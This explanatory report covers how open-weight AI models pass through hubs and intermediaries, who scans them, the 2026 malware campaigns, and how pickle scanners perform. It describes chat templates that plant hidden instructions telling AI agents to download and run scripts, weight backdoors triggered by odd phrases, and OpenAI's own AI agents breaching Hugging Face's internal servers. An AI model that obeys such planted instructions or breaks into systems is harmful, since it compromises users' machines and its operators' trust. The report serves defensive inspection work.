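# Independent inspection of AI model supply chains: why it is missing and what a working regime would require

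## How models reach their users, and what inspection means

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Most people get such models from a hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download them. Hugging Face is the largest; others include ModelScope, Kaggle and Ollama's library. Often several people, strangers to both the developer and the user, have changed the model before it reaches the user. The model supply chain consists of the training data, the developer, the modifiers, the hub, the software that loads the files, and the company that deploys the model.

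Inspecting that chain means checking that the files at the end of it are safe to run and are what their publisher says they are. Programmers have long had a similar problem with software packages from public registries, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the model hubs as increasingly like those registries. A model is harder to inspect than a package, though, because its behaviour is encoded in millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

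There are also millions of models. Hugging Face's *Models* page showed a count of 3,192,960 on 28 October 2026. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February, so the hub gained more than half a million in eight months. In July 2024 the figure was 760,460, according to Stalnaker's *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), reports the hub's own figure of about two million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or about 6,600 a day, apparently including datasets and demo applications as well as models. Other hubs also host models, so Hugging Face's count is a minimum for the total.

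A small share of models accounts for much of the use. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring survey of the hub that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while the 200 most popular models drew 49.6% of all downloads. An inspector who checked only those 200 models could therefore cover about half of all downloads. The other half is spread across some two million repositories, most of which have attracted little visible attention. Among 967,002 models at least six months old and of a reasonable size, Wu and colleagues found only 66,909 with at least two likes.

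### From a developer to a shop's chat window

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose language model with eight billion weights and publishes it on a hub. A freelancer wants a version that deals politely with complaints and returns, so she trains an adapter, a small file of weight changes that works only on top of the developer's model, and publishes it in her own folder. A hobbyist permanently merges the adapter into the base model, compresses the result to fit on an ordinary graphics card, and uploads it under his own name. A furniture retailer searches the hub for "customer service", finds the hobbyist's version, and connects it to the chat window on its website.

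The retailer now serves its customers using a file from a man it knows only by username. He made it from a file by a woman he also knows only by username, and the developer has never heard of any of the three.

AI models commonly reach their users through intermediaries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a new layer of people and groups who compress, adapt and repackage base models. According to Hugging Face, unaffiliated developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. By March 2026, people had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) put the number at over 170,000 by the end of November.

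An altered copy of a model is sometimes downloaded more often than the original. In late October, Hugging Face's page of trending models showed 1.38 million downloads for an outside research group's compressed copy of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, compared with 117,000 for DeepSeek's own copy. The counts include automated downloads, so neither is a count of people, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many users of the model never use DeepSeek's own files.

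### What is in the folder

Each of these people publishes a repository, which Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* defines as a version-controlled folder that can contain any files. Five kinds of file matter for inspection.

The weights take up nearly all the space. A short text file, the configuration file, gives the model's dimensions and settings, such as the number of layers and the longest input the model accepts. Some repositories include custom Python code that the loading software has to run because it does not already support the model's design. The chat template is text that formats each conversation before the model reads it. It marks where the customer's message starts and stops, and it can add standing instructions that the customer never sees. The model card is a README file that describes the model for human readers. It usually also contains a block of machine-readable metadata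 where the publisher can name the licence, the training datasets and the base model.

Model cards vary widely. Stalnaker found an OpenAI image model with 5.8 million downloads whose card was almost empty. He also found that Hugging Face's staff had written the cards for two Microsoft models because Microsoft's team had not.

The weights are the only part of the folder that a person cannot open and read, and they are the slowest part to change on purpose. Anyone can edit a chat template in a minute, and the model will answer differently even though its weights are unchanged.

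Model weights come in several file formats. Pickle is Python's general-purpose format for saving objects. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) explains that loading a pickle file can run code that its author placed inside. Safetensors holds arrays of numbers and a short header, and is not meant to run code. GGUF, the usual format for compressed models on personal computers, packs weights, settings and often the chat template into one file, and it also has no provision for running code on loading.

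### Four ways of making one model from another

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. It can change every weight, and it produces a new set as large as the old one. The freelancer could have done this, but it would have taken more computing power and an upload of about 16 gigabytes.

She made an adapter instead. The common kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Training leaves the base model alone and learns a separate set of changes, often a hundredth of the base model's size or less, which the loading software applies on top. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of LoRAs on Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands. The same study gathered those for one popular base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, and found 958 usable. Some of the rejects had dimensions that did not fit the base model their publishers had named,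 and others contained abnormally large or invalid numbers. These faults show no sign of malice, but the mismatched dimensions show that a publisher's statement about an adapter's base can be wrong.

One kind of merging, the hobbyist's, adds the adapter's changes to the base weights, leaving no separate adapter in his repository to examine. The other kind combines whole models. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) used the MergeKit tool to stack layers from a Llama 2 base model and layers from its chat-tuned version, with no averaging and no further training. The input layer came from one model and the output layer from the other, and nobody had trained the combined model as a whole.

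Quantization, the compression step, stores each weight with fewer bits, typically four instead of sixteen, which reduces the hobbyist's 16 gigabytes to four or five. The rounding slightly changes almost every number in the file. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) points to three export tools that choose scales and break rounding ties by different rules, so the same merged model can produce different bytes depending on which tool the publisher used.

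Publishers rarely record which release of the conversion program they used. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) checked the model cards of 198 quantized repositories whose files had been produced with llama.cpp, a widely used conversion program. Only 19 cards gave the release, and 18 of those came from two publishers' standard templates. None of the 198 listed the compiler used to build the program or the processor it was built for. If the retailer hired someone to repeat the hobbyist's conversion, the two files could easily differ, and the difference would not show whether the hobbyist's file was a faithful conversion.

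Real chains are more complicated than the invented one. A model can have several parent models, and Stalnaker notes that one model's output can become another's training data, so a model's ancestry can branch and even loop.

### Four questions about one download

An inspector who opens the hobbyist's repository on the retailer's behalf can make four separate checks: scan the files for harmful code, verify the signature to confirm that the publisher approved them, use lineage records to trace which models this one descends from, and test the model for hidden behaviour.

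| Question | What a yes tells the retailer | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Are the files free of harmful code? | Loading the model will not compromise the server | The model may offer a full refund to anyone who types a certain odd phrase |
| Are these exactly the files the publisher approved? | Nobody swapped them after the hobbyist released them | The hobbyist may have approved a bad file, knowingly or not |
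| Is the account of the model's ancestors true and complete? | The model really does come from that developer's base and that freelancer's adapter | The adapter itself may carry the refund trick |
| Does the model behave acceptably, even under unusual inputs? | The chat window will not embarrass the shop | The repository may include code that steals passwords on loading |

The refund trick is an example of a backdoor, which is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A backdoor needs no executable code because it can consist entirely of a pattern in the model's weights. A safetensors file can therefore contain a backdoor and still correctly pass any scan for malicious code.

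A signature is a cryptographic proof that a named identity approved exactly these files. It lets a user confirm that nobody tampered with them on the way, according to *Sentry* (2025). If the hobbyist signs his upload, the retailer can confirm that the file is his, but not that he started from the real base model. The signature also doesn't show how the file reached the retailer. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a file signed through Sigstore, a common signing system, carries the same signature on any registry it is uploaded to. A signature also protects only the files it covers. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole folder and treat templates and configuration as material to edit freely, so the weights can have a valid signature even if a stranger has rewritten the chat template.

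A model's descent is hard to establish, partly because names are ambiguous. Stalnaker counted 16,477 cases in which a publisher named a base model without naming its owner. One popular name, "roberta-base", belonged to 39 models besides the well-known one. Even if the hobbyist correctly identified both parent models by unique identifiers, the retailer would know whose work it was running but not whether the freelancer's training examples were sound. The original model's training data is often undisclosed too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with disclosed training data drew 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and only 39% in 2025.

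Finally, testing a model's behaviour reveals little about its files. A model can answer every test question correctly even after a script in the same folder has copied the server's passwords. The tests also do not establish which model it was derived from, so a model that performs well may still be based on one whose licence forbids commercial use.

In practice, people use a file's origin to guess whether it is safe. A file with a valid signature from a famous laboratory is probably harmless, but that inference depends on the laboratory's reputation, its competence and what it stands to lose. The signature only identifies the laboratory. Further down the supply chain, a signature identifies a freelancer or hobbyist who has no reputation to judge by.

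### Who counts as independent

It also matters who does the inspecting, and product certification sorts inspectors by their stake in the product. In first-party inspection, the maker checks its own work, as when the developer runs safety tests before release or the hobbyist scans his own upload. In second-party inspection, the customer or someone acting for the customer does the checking, as when the retailer tries out the model before launch. Third-party inspection is done by someone who neither supplies the product nor intends to use it.

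A hub is hard to classify under this scheme. It is loosely a third party, because it did not make the hobbyist's model and will not run it in a shop. But it hosts the file, and its business depends on people uploading and downloading freely, so the test for independence must be stricter. An inspection is independent only if the inspector did not publish the model, does not host it, does not profit from it, and reports the findings openly. The inspector may charge a fee for the work, as long as the fee does not depend on the verdict or on how many people then download the model.

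The retailer's own trial does not count as independent inspection, because the retailer hopes to make money from the model and will probably keep the results to itself. Hugging Face's scanning does not count either. Pradhan and colleagues list several outside tools that the hub runs on uploads, including scanners from the security company JFrog and from VirusTotal, but Hugging Face is still inspecting files it hosts, however good the tools are. A university group that tests a sample of public models and publishes its findings would count, provided it has no stake in the models. That does not mean the group covered many models or did the work well.

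A change of ownership can move an inspector from one of these categories to another. In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia to spend $13 billion on Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia has released more than 500 models on the hub. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a promise about access, saying that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Under Nvidia's ownership, the hub's scans of Nvidia's models would be first-party inspection, and its scans of some other companies' models would be inspection by a competitor.

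## Who inspects public models today, and what they have found

Hugging Face scans the files people upload to it, while security companies, academics, individuals and governments examine whichever public models concern them.

| Inspector | What it examines | Who chooses the models | Who pays | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Uploaded files, for malware and dangerous code | The hub, which scans uploads in general | The hub | A short verdict on each file |
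| Companies whose scanners the hub runs (Protect AI, JFrog, VirusTotal) | The same uploads, each with its own tool | The hub | Mainly customers for their security products | Verdicts, running totals, some research |
| Other security companies | Suspicious repositories, mostly for malware | The company | Customers for its products | Advisories on its website |
| Academic groups | A sample of models, for one research question | The researchers | Universities and research grants | Papers, often with data |
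| Lone researchers | New uploads, or one type of file | The researcher | Usually nobody | Web posts and free tools |
| Government institutes | Capabilities and safeguards of prominent models | The institute, often by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | Selected evaluations |

### The hub's own scans

Hugging Face comes closest to systematic inspection because it scans uploads in general, not just a sample. According to The Next Web (2026), one of its partners, the security company Protect AI, had examined more than four million models by May and identified about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. The hub had fewer than 3.2 million public models at the time, so the four million probably include models that their publishers later changed or deleted. About one model in 77 had an issue, far more than the number of confirmed attacks, so many of the "suspicious" files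 are presumably harmless.

VirusTotal runs a file through many antivirus products at once. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, notes that Hugging Face uploads repository files to VirusTotal, where researchers with a subscription can retrieve them. Investigators can therefore study a malicious model after Hugging Face has taken it down, but they must pay for access.

The hub's virus scan also has a limit of 2 gigabytes per file, according to Hugging Face documentation cited in KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report on attacks in November. The scan would skip the hobbyist's compressed customer-service model, which is four or five gigabytes.

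Platforms do not always remove models that have been flagged as unsafe. In May, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described an adapter whose files ran commands when loaded, gathered information about the machine and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had already flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

### Inspectors outside the hub

Security companies search the hub for malware on their own initiative. Their advisories usually list the fingerprints of the malicious files, so other people can check whether they have the same files. Some companies also look for problems other than malware. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* examined the templates inside GGUF files for instructions that might change a model's answers, and assumed that the rest of the file was legitimate.

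These companies do not profit when a particular model does well, but they sell protection against the threats they describe, so they have some reason to exaggerate those threats. Hugging Face runs JFrog's scanner, and JFrog's researchers also publish reports on malware that reached the hub anyway.

Academic groups, such as Wu and colleagues, mostly study one question using a single sample of models collected at one time. They explain their methods in more detail than most company advisories do. But their studies rarely continue after publication, so a paper about models uploaded last spring does not help the retailer assess a model uploaded yesterday.

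Lone researchers come closest to the definition of an independent inspector. Ali found the malicious adapter during an automated scan of recent uploads. In November, Düzgün (2026), who publishes under the project name Malspark, reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. He found five malicious repositories, published the evidence and released a free tool that looks for the same techniques. He did this voluntarily and has no duty to repeat it.

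Government institutes concentrate on the best-known models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test what these models can do and how well their safeguards hold, often before release. In 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. These evaluations cover the developer's own release, so users learn little from them about copies that third parties have altered.

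### Other hubs

It is hard to tell whether the other hubs scan uploads at all. The Chinese hub ModelScope removed accounts linked to a malware campaign this autumn after receiving complaints, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. ModelScope evidently acts on complaints, but we can't tell from this whether it also looks for malware itself.

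The evidence about Ollama is less reassuring. One of the two accounts behind Düzgün's five repositories had also put a model in Ollama's library. On 29 November, two days after Düzgün's report appeared, KIberblick found that the model's hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, matched that of a malicious file in the report. The model was still available, and its page showed 173 downloads. Ollama could have caught it without any scanning by comparing its stored hashes with a published list of malicious ones.

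### The July breach and the sale to Nvidia

The hub's verdicts and files are only as trustworthy as the hub's own systems, which an intruder broke into in July. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the attack. A malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets on the hub, which gave the intruder control of a server. The intruder then collected credentials belonging to Hugging Face's internal services and spent a weekend moving through its computer clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools, were responsible.

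The agents got in through the systems that open files uploaded by strangers. Any inspector who opens such files at scale runs a similar risk and has to isolate the machines used for inspection.

Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (its hosted demo applications), Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). This is somewhat reassuring, because the company had investigated the intrusion and had the internal records. But Hugging Face also had the most to lose from reporting tampering, and a lack of evidence does not prove that none occurred. Users who recorded a file's hash before July can compare it with the hash of the file now on the hub, but others mostly have to rely on Hugging Face's statement.

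The breach did not stop people from publishing models. The number of public models rose by about 80,000 between 28 October and Düzgün's scan on 26 November, or roughly 2,800 a day, compared with an average of about 2,200 a day between late February and late October. Upload counts are a poor measure of trust, however, because many publishers have nowhere comparable to go.

It is unclear whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has closed. Once it has, Nvidia will control which scanners the hub runs, what happens to a model that fails a scan, and what the hub tells the public after a breach. Nvidia also publishes its own models on the hub, and it would then be the main source of assurance that nobody had tampered with the files there.

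### The attacks of 2026

In March someone published a repository disguised as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2. It contained just a small pickle file, not a model, and loading the file gave a stranger remote control of the machine. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, a report on the same personal website as Ali's, every scanner on the hub had either passed the file or not yet processed it.

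The best-known case, from May, was an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model released in late April that finds and removes personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the imitation had a similar name and a model card copied almost word for word. The attacker had added an instruction to run a script from the folder. On Windows machines, the script installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

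The imitation topped the hub's list of trending repositories, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly fake. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. Some of the same accounts followed another publisher, whose six repositories contained a nearly identical script. That publisher had uploaded all six on 24 April, almost two weeks before the imitation drew attention. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled access to the fake Privacy Filter.

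A longer campaign began in September. Pluto Security found seven accounts hosting 31 malicious repositories, most of them posing as small test versions of Qwen2. According to Antipov's account of the findings, the attacker wanted servers with powerful graphics cards. If a server's owner allowed a repository's code to run, it installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also let the attacker control the server remotely. The most popular repository contained no model. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

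On 24 November JFrog reported a campaign that an AI agent had apparently built. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent uploaded a fake Llama model designed to steal credentials from servers. Fourteen seconds later the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine and published the operator's API key and database password. The account returned five hours later under a new name with a repository that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on the repository.

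The five repositories Düzgün found came from two accounts and all advertised "uncensored" models. The account Mir2k published two models with a Windows trojan hidden in a part of the file that model software ignores. It later changed their chat templates so that the models would prompt users to run a command that started the trojan. The account timdedid published three copies of one small model, whose template inserted a hidden instruction for AI agents to download and run a script.

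The dates below come from Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026), and the download figures for the two accounts come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

| Repositories | Uploaded | Found by | Time to discovery | Downloads | Takedown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 with a malicious pickle file | 27 March | Lone researcher | 3 days | 108 | After the report |
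| Six repositories linked to the fake Privacy Filter | 24 April | HiddenLayer | About 13 days | Not reported | Not reported |
| Malicious adapter | Not reported | Ali | Not reported | Not reported | Flagged, but still available on 5 May |
| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter | 6 or 7 May | HiddenLayer | Under a day | About 244,000, probably inflated | By 8 May |
| 31 repositories, most posing as Qwen2 | From September | Pluto Security | Not reported | Over 32,000, including 28,412 for one repository | After complaints; one copy still available on 31 October |
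| 13 repositories from the agent-built campaign | 24 November | JFrog | Same day | No known victims | Same day |
| Two Mir2k models | 22 and 24 November | Düzgün | 2 to 4 days | 1,946 by 27 November | By 28 November |
| Three timdedid models | 21 and 22 November | Düzgün | 4 to 5 days | 482 by 27 November | By 28 November |

Accounts differ on when Mir2k uploaded its two models. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, which relays a story from the Japanese site Gigazine, gives 14 and 16 November, while KIberblick and Faisal both give 22 and 24 November. ThreatRoundup's detailed summary of Düzgün's report supports the later dates, since it says Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November. Mir2k created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty, and Gigazine may have mistaken the 14 for the date. If the earlier dates were right, the trojan would have been on the hub for 12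 days before discovery instead of four.

All the accounts agree that Mir2k changed the templates on 26 November. Düzgün ran his scan the same day. An inspector who read only the templates a day earlier would have found nothing wrong with either model. People who downloaded the models before the change have the trojan on their disks, but not the instruction that triggers it.

Outsiders reported every attack in the table. Hugging Face usually acted quickly, within a day or two of learning about an attack, but removals did not stop the attackers. After Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts behind the fake Qwen2 models, 19 more repositories appeared within days. Attackers can open new accounts for free, and a copy on another hub can stay up after the original is deleted.

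Criminals also use Hugging Face as free web hosting. In January the security company Bitdefender found a fake Android antivirus app that downloaded its malware from a Hugging Face repository. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* reports that a replacement appeared under a new name as soon as the campaign ended. In April, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) described an attacker who stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets.

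The largest such campaign came at the end of November and was aimed at Roblox players. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes 3,501 Spaces and at least 201 model repositories that JFrog connected to it. The table omits these cases because they threaten the public more than they threaten people who run models, but they show how much an attacker can publish before anyone stops him.

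### What the scan of 3.27 million repositories covered

Düzgün searched 3.27 million repositories for two tricks, chat templates with hidden instructions and programs appended to GGUF files, and found five malicious repositories. That is about 1.5 per million, but most of the repositories could not have contained the main thing he was looking for. Faisal puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so the rate among them is about one in 45,000. Other formats can also carry a malicious template, and ThreatRoundup reports that Düzgün parsed 572,184 templates in all.

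The five findings look solid. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, and KIberblick's hash comparison independently linked the copy on Ollama to one of the files. The headline claim of more than 2,400 victims is weaker, because Hugging Face counts downloads and not people, a caveat that appears in the report's own text. Nobody knows how many machines the trojan infected. Loading a Mir2k model did no harm by itself, since the user also had to run the command. Faisal mentions a later count of 2,807 downloads, so people or automated systems were still fetching the files after Düzgün published his warning.

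*Canary*, an anonymous and undated project, audited 185,000 GGUF models and reported 24 malicious templates, nearly five times as many as Düzgün found in a smaller set. Twenty tried to run code on the machine that loaded the model. The other four changed the model's answers under certain conditions, and one of these made the model insert a link without disclosing why.

Both results may be right. Hugging Face could have removed some repositories between the audits. The projects may also use different criteria, because *Canary* counts dangerous constructions in a template, and an abandoned experiment can contain one. The link-inserting template came from a repository with "test" in its name. *Canary* also claims no false positives while describing its findings as risk indicators and not verdicts, which is hard to reconcile. Together, the results suggest that the hub has somewhere between five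 and a few dozen malicious templates, not counting other kinds of malicious files.

### Few attacks or weak detection

The incidents in the table involve 58 repositories, some of which were only the attackers' own tests. That is a tiny number for a hub of this size, which could mean that few people attack the hub through models or that inspectors miss most of those who do.

The number of detections depends on the number of attacks and the chance of catching each one. Five detections could come from five attacks and a perfect scan, or from 500 attacks and a scan that catches one in a hundred. Biologists counting fish in a lake have the same problem, and they solve it by sampling twice. If one inspector finds *n*₁ malicious models, another independently finds *n*₂, and *m* models appear on both lists, the total is roughly *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*. If two inspectors found 24 and 5 models, the estimate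 would be 30 if four were on both lists and 120 if only one was.

Düzgün's list and *Canary*'s cannot be used for this calculation, because they date from different times and count different things. Even two surveys done at the same time and counting the same things would give only a lower limit if neither tool could detect a certain kind of attack. It seems that nobody has carried out such a pair of surveys on a model hub.

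Some evidence suggests that attacks really are rare. An attacker needs people to choose the malicious model, and most models on the hub attract almost nobody. The fake Privacy Filter apparently needed hundreds of fake accounts to get noticed. Criminals who want a large audience may do better with thousands of fake pages about video games. The rewards also look modest, at $5,000 for a campaign of 31 repositories. Some malicious uploads are demonstrations by security researchers rather than ordinary attacks.

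The evidence for weak detection is stronger. The hub's scanners passed or had not processed the fake Qwen2 model in March. They missed the September campaign even though one of its repositories reached 28,412 downloads, and they gave no warning about the agent-built campaign's second model. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus products and pickle scanners raised no alert on Düzgün's five models while they were live. The malicious adapter is the only case in the table with a clear record that the hub's scanners flagged the danger before an outsider reported it.

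Several discoveries also depended on the attackers' carelessness. Pluto Security uncovered the first wave of fake Qwen2 models because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. The agent-built campaign leaked its operator's passwords. The fake Privacy Filter was at the top of the trending list, where someone was bound to examine it. A careful attacker with one plausible model and a few hundred downloads would have given investigators none of these leads.

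Relatedly, the short discovery times in the table are misleading because they cover only attacks that somebody discovered. The table omits any malicious model that has sat unnoticed since January. Older cases suggest how long attacks can go undetected. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that two models with malicious code apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months, until the company ReversingLabs found them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* describes 42 fake login pages that Aikido Security found on the hub this October, 23 of which were more than a year old.

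The record gives a minimum for the number of attacks but no useful maximum. A search of every repository on the hub for two known tricks found five cases, which does not support the claim that the hub is full of malware. The record also shows that an attacker who gets past the scanners can expect the malicious upload to stay online until an outsider happens to notice it.

These findings all concern harmful code and doctored templates. None of the reports used for the table describes a backdoor in a model's weights. However, scans for harmful code would not reveal such a backdoor, so the lack of reported cases is not evidence that public models are free of them.

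## Scanning model files for harmful code

Most known attacks in 2026 depended on code that ran on the victim's machine, and the hub's scanners exist mainly to find such code. They can miss a malicious file or flag a harmless one. Researchers have measured both kinds of error, mostly on pickle files, which are hard to judge because each one is in effect a small program.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

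A model in a computer's memory is a collection of linked objects: arrays of weights, the layers that hold them, and settings. Pickle saves the collection as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When someone loads the file, a small interpreter built into Python carries out these instructions one by one (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PickleBall*, 2025).

Most of the instructions do routine work, such as creating a list and putting numbers in it. Others fetch a function from any Python library on the machine and call it with inputs stored in the file. Pickle needs these because, for example, it rebuilds an array of weights by calling the numerical library's own function for making arrays. But the same instructions can also call a function that runs operating-system commands. If the freelancer had published her adapter as a pickle file, loading it could have copied the retailer's passwords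 before the model answered any customers.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into imports, which fetch a function or object; invocations, which call it; and alterations, which change something that already exists. Ordinary models use all three, so a scanner can't simply reject every file that contains them.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a format without instructions of this kind, and GGUF followed in August 2023. Pickle has become less common since then but is still in use. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that dated from July 2025 to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of them. The most popular of these files came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

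In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories. They counted repositories of every age, so much of the gap probably comes from older models that people still use. Many publishers also keep a pickle copy next to the safetensors version for old software. Repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month and those with only pickle had over 400 million, but these counts don't show which copy people loaded.

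### Four ways to judge a file

A denylist scanner reads a model file's instructions without running them and flags the file if they call a function on a list of dangerous ones. ModelScan, a free tool from Protect AI, works this way. It misses any dangerous function that is not on the list.

An allowlist scanner flags every function that is not on a list of harmless ones. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, has such a short list that it flags almost every real model. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, uses both an allowlist and a denylist.

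A restricted loader calls only the functions on an allowlist when it loads a file. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has loaded files this way by default since version 2.6. The protection is strong, but it also blocks legitimate models. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, Kellas and colleagues found 219 (15.4%) with at least one file that the loader would block.

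Library developers sometimes respond by switching the restriction off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this because its models need functions that PyTorch's list leaves out. One Flair model has been downloaded more than a million times, and anyone who loads it has to rely on Hugging Face's scan, which flags parts of the file as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues checked that model by hand and found it harmless.

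Their own loader, PickleBall, analyses each library's source code to find which functions its models need, then builds a separate allowlist for that library. It refused all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. PyTorch's loader loaded 22% fewer harmless models. PickleBall did worst on YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. According to Qin and colleagues, it failed to load 36 of the 51 YOLO models in the test.

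In sandboxed execution, the inspector loads the model in an isolated environment and records what it does to the rest of the computer, rather than examining the instructions in its files. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, built such a system on the observation that loading a model is predictable. The software reads the model's files and sets aside memory, and it has no reason to contact a remote server or start another program. They ran about 1,600 harmless models and listed 27 expected kinds of action. The system flags any other action, however the attacker wrote the file. It caught all 31 attacks in one test, including four that used a flaw not yet made public.

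The sandbox also has drawbacks. It can run a model only if every library the model needs is present, and the researchers left out 12% of the files they had collected from Hugging Face because some library was missing. Supporting a new framework takes an experienced analyst a day or two. A malicious file might also run harmlessly in the sandbox and attack later. The system has no defence against that, although the researchers know of no model file that has done this.

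### How often the scanners are wrong

Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found, 685 had no valid scan result on Hugging Face. One of these came from IBM and had 2.6 million downloads a month. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of the others "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe".

The researchers checked the 685 unscanned files and the 21 "unsafe" ones by hand and found nothing malicious, so every "unsafe" label in this sample was a false alarm. Most of the 21 were YOLO models that call getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by its name. YOLO files use it to find a function in one of their own layers, but an attacker could use it too, so the scanners flag any use of it.

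The label may still be useful, since these were popular repositories, where somebody is most likely to have noticed an attack already. The researchers also didn't inspect the 5,840 "safe" files by hand, so their results don't show how many attacks the hub missed. When they ran PickleScan themselves on the 706 harmless files, it flagged 177 (25%).

Qin and colleagues built DITTO to judge a function by how a file uses it. The tool follows the same path through the file as the loading software, but records the risky steps without carrying them out. It then discards the routine steps, which shrinks the record by almost 90% on average. In one malicious file, this reduced 258 steps to the two that mattered. A language model then decides whether the remaining steps are consistent with the ordinary rebuilding of a model.

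The researchers compared DITTO with three existing scanners on PickleBench, a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models they assembled from public uploads and earlier research.

| Scanner | How it judges a file | Files it could scan | False alarms | Missed attacks | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
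| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | Use of each function, judged by a language model | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

The error rates cover only the files a scanner could read, which makes the weaker tools look better than they are. ModelScan passed seven attacks as safe and failed to scan about nine more, so it gave no warning about roughly 16 of the 92 attacks. PickleScan's perfect score also leaves out at least seven attacks it could not scan.

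DITTO's results are very good, but the same team built the tool and the test. The test also used only 92 attacks, so a scanner that misses 3% of attacks would have about a 6% chance of catching them all.

DITTO's accuracy also depends on which language model it uses. The main results came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small older model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 attacks, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no errors. An inspector who changed the language model would have to repeat the whole test. In seven of DITTO's 20 false alarms over three runs, the language model described the file's behaviour as harmless and then called the file malicious. Qin and colleagues also concede that an attacker might be able to mislead the language model, and they ran only preliminary tests of this.

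The studies also disagree about what counts as malicious. The 24 attacks that DITTO missed with GPT-4.1 nano were demonstrations, which might run a command to print a message but did no damage. Digregorio and colleagues tried their sandbox on the models from the PickleBall study and decided that 21 of the 80 supposedly malicious models they tested were harmless, 18 of them because they only printed a message.

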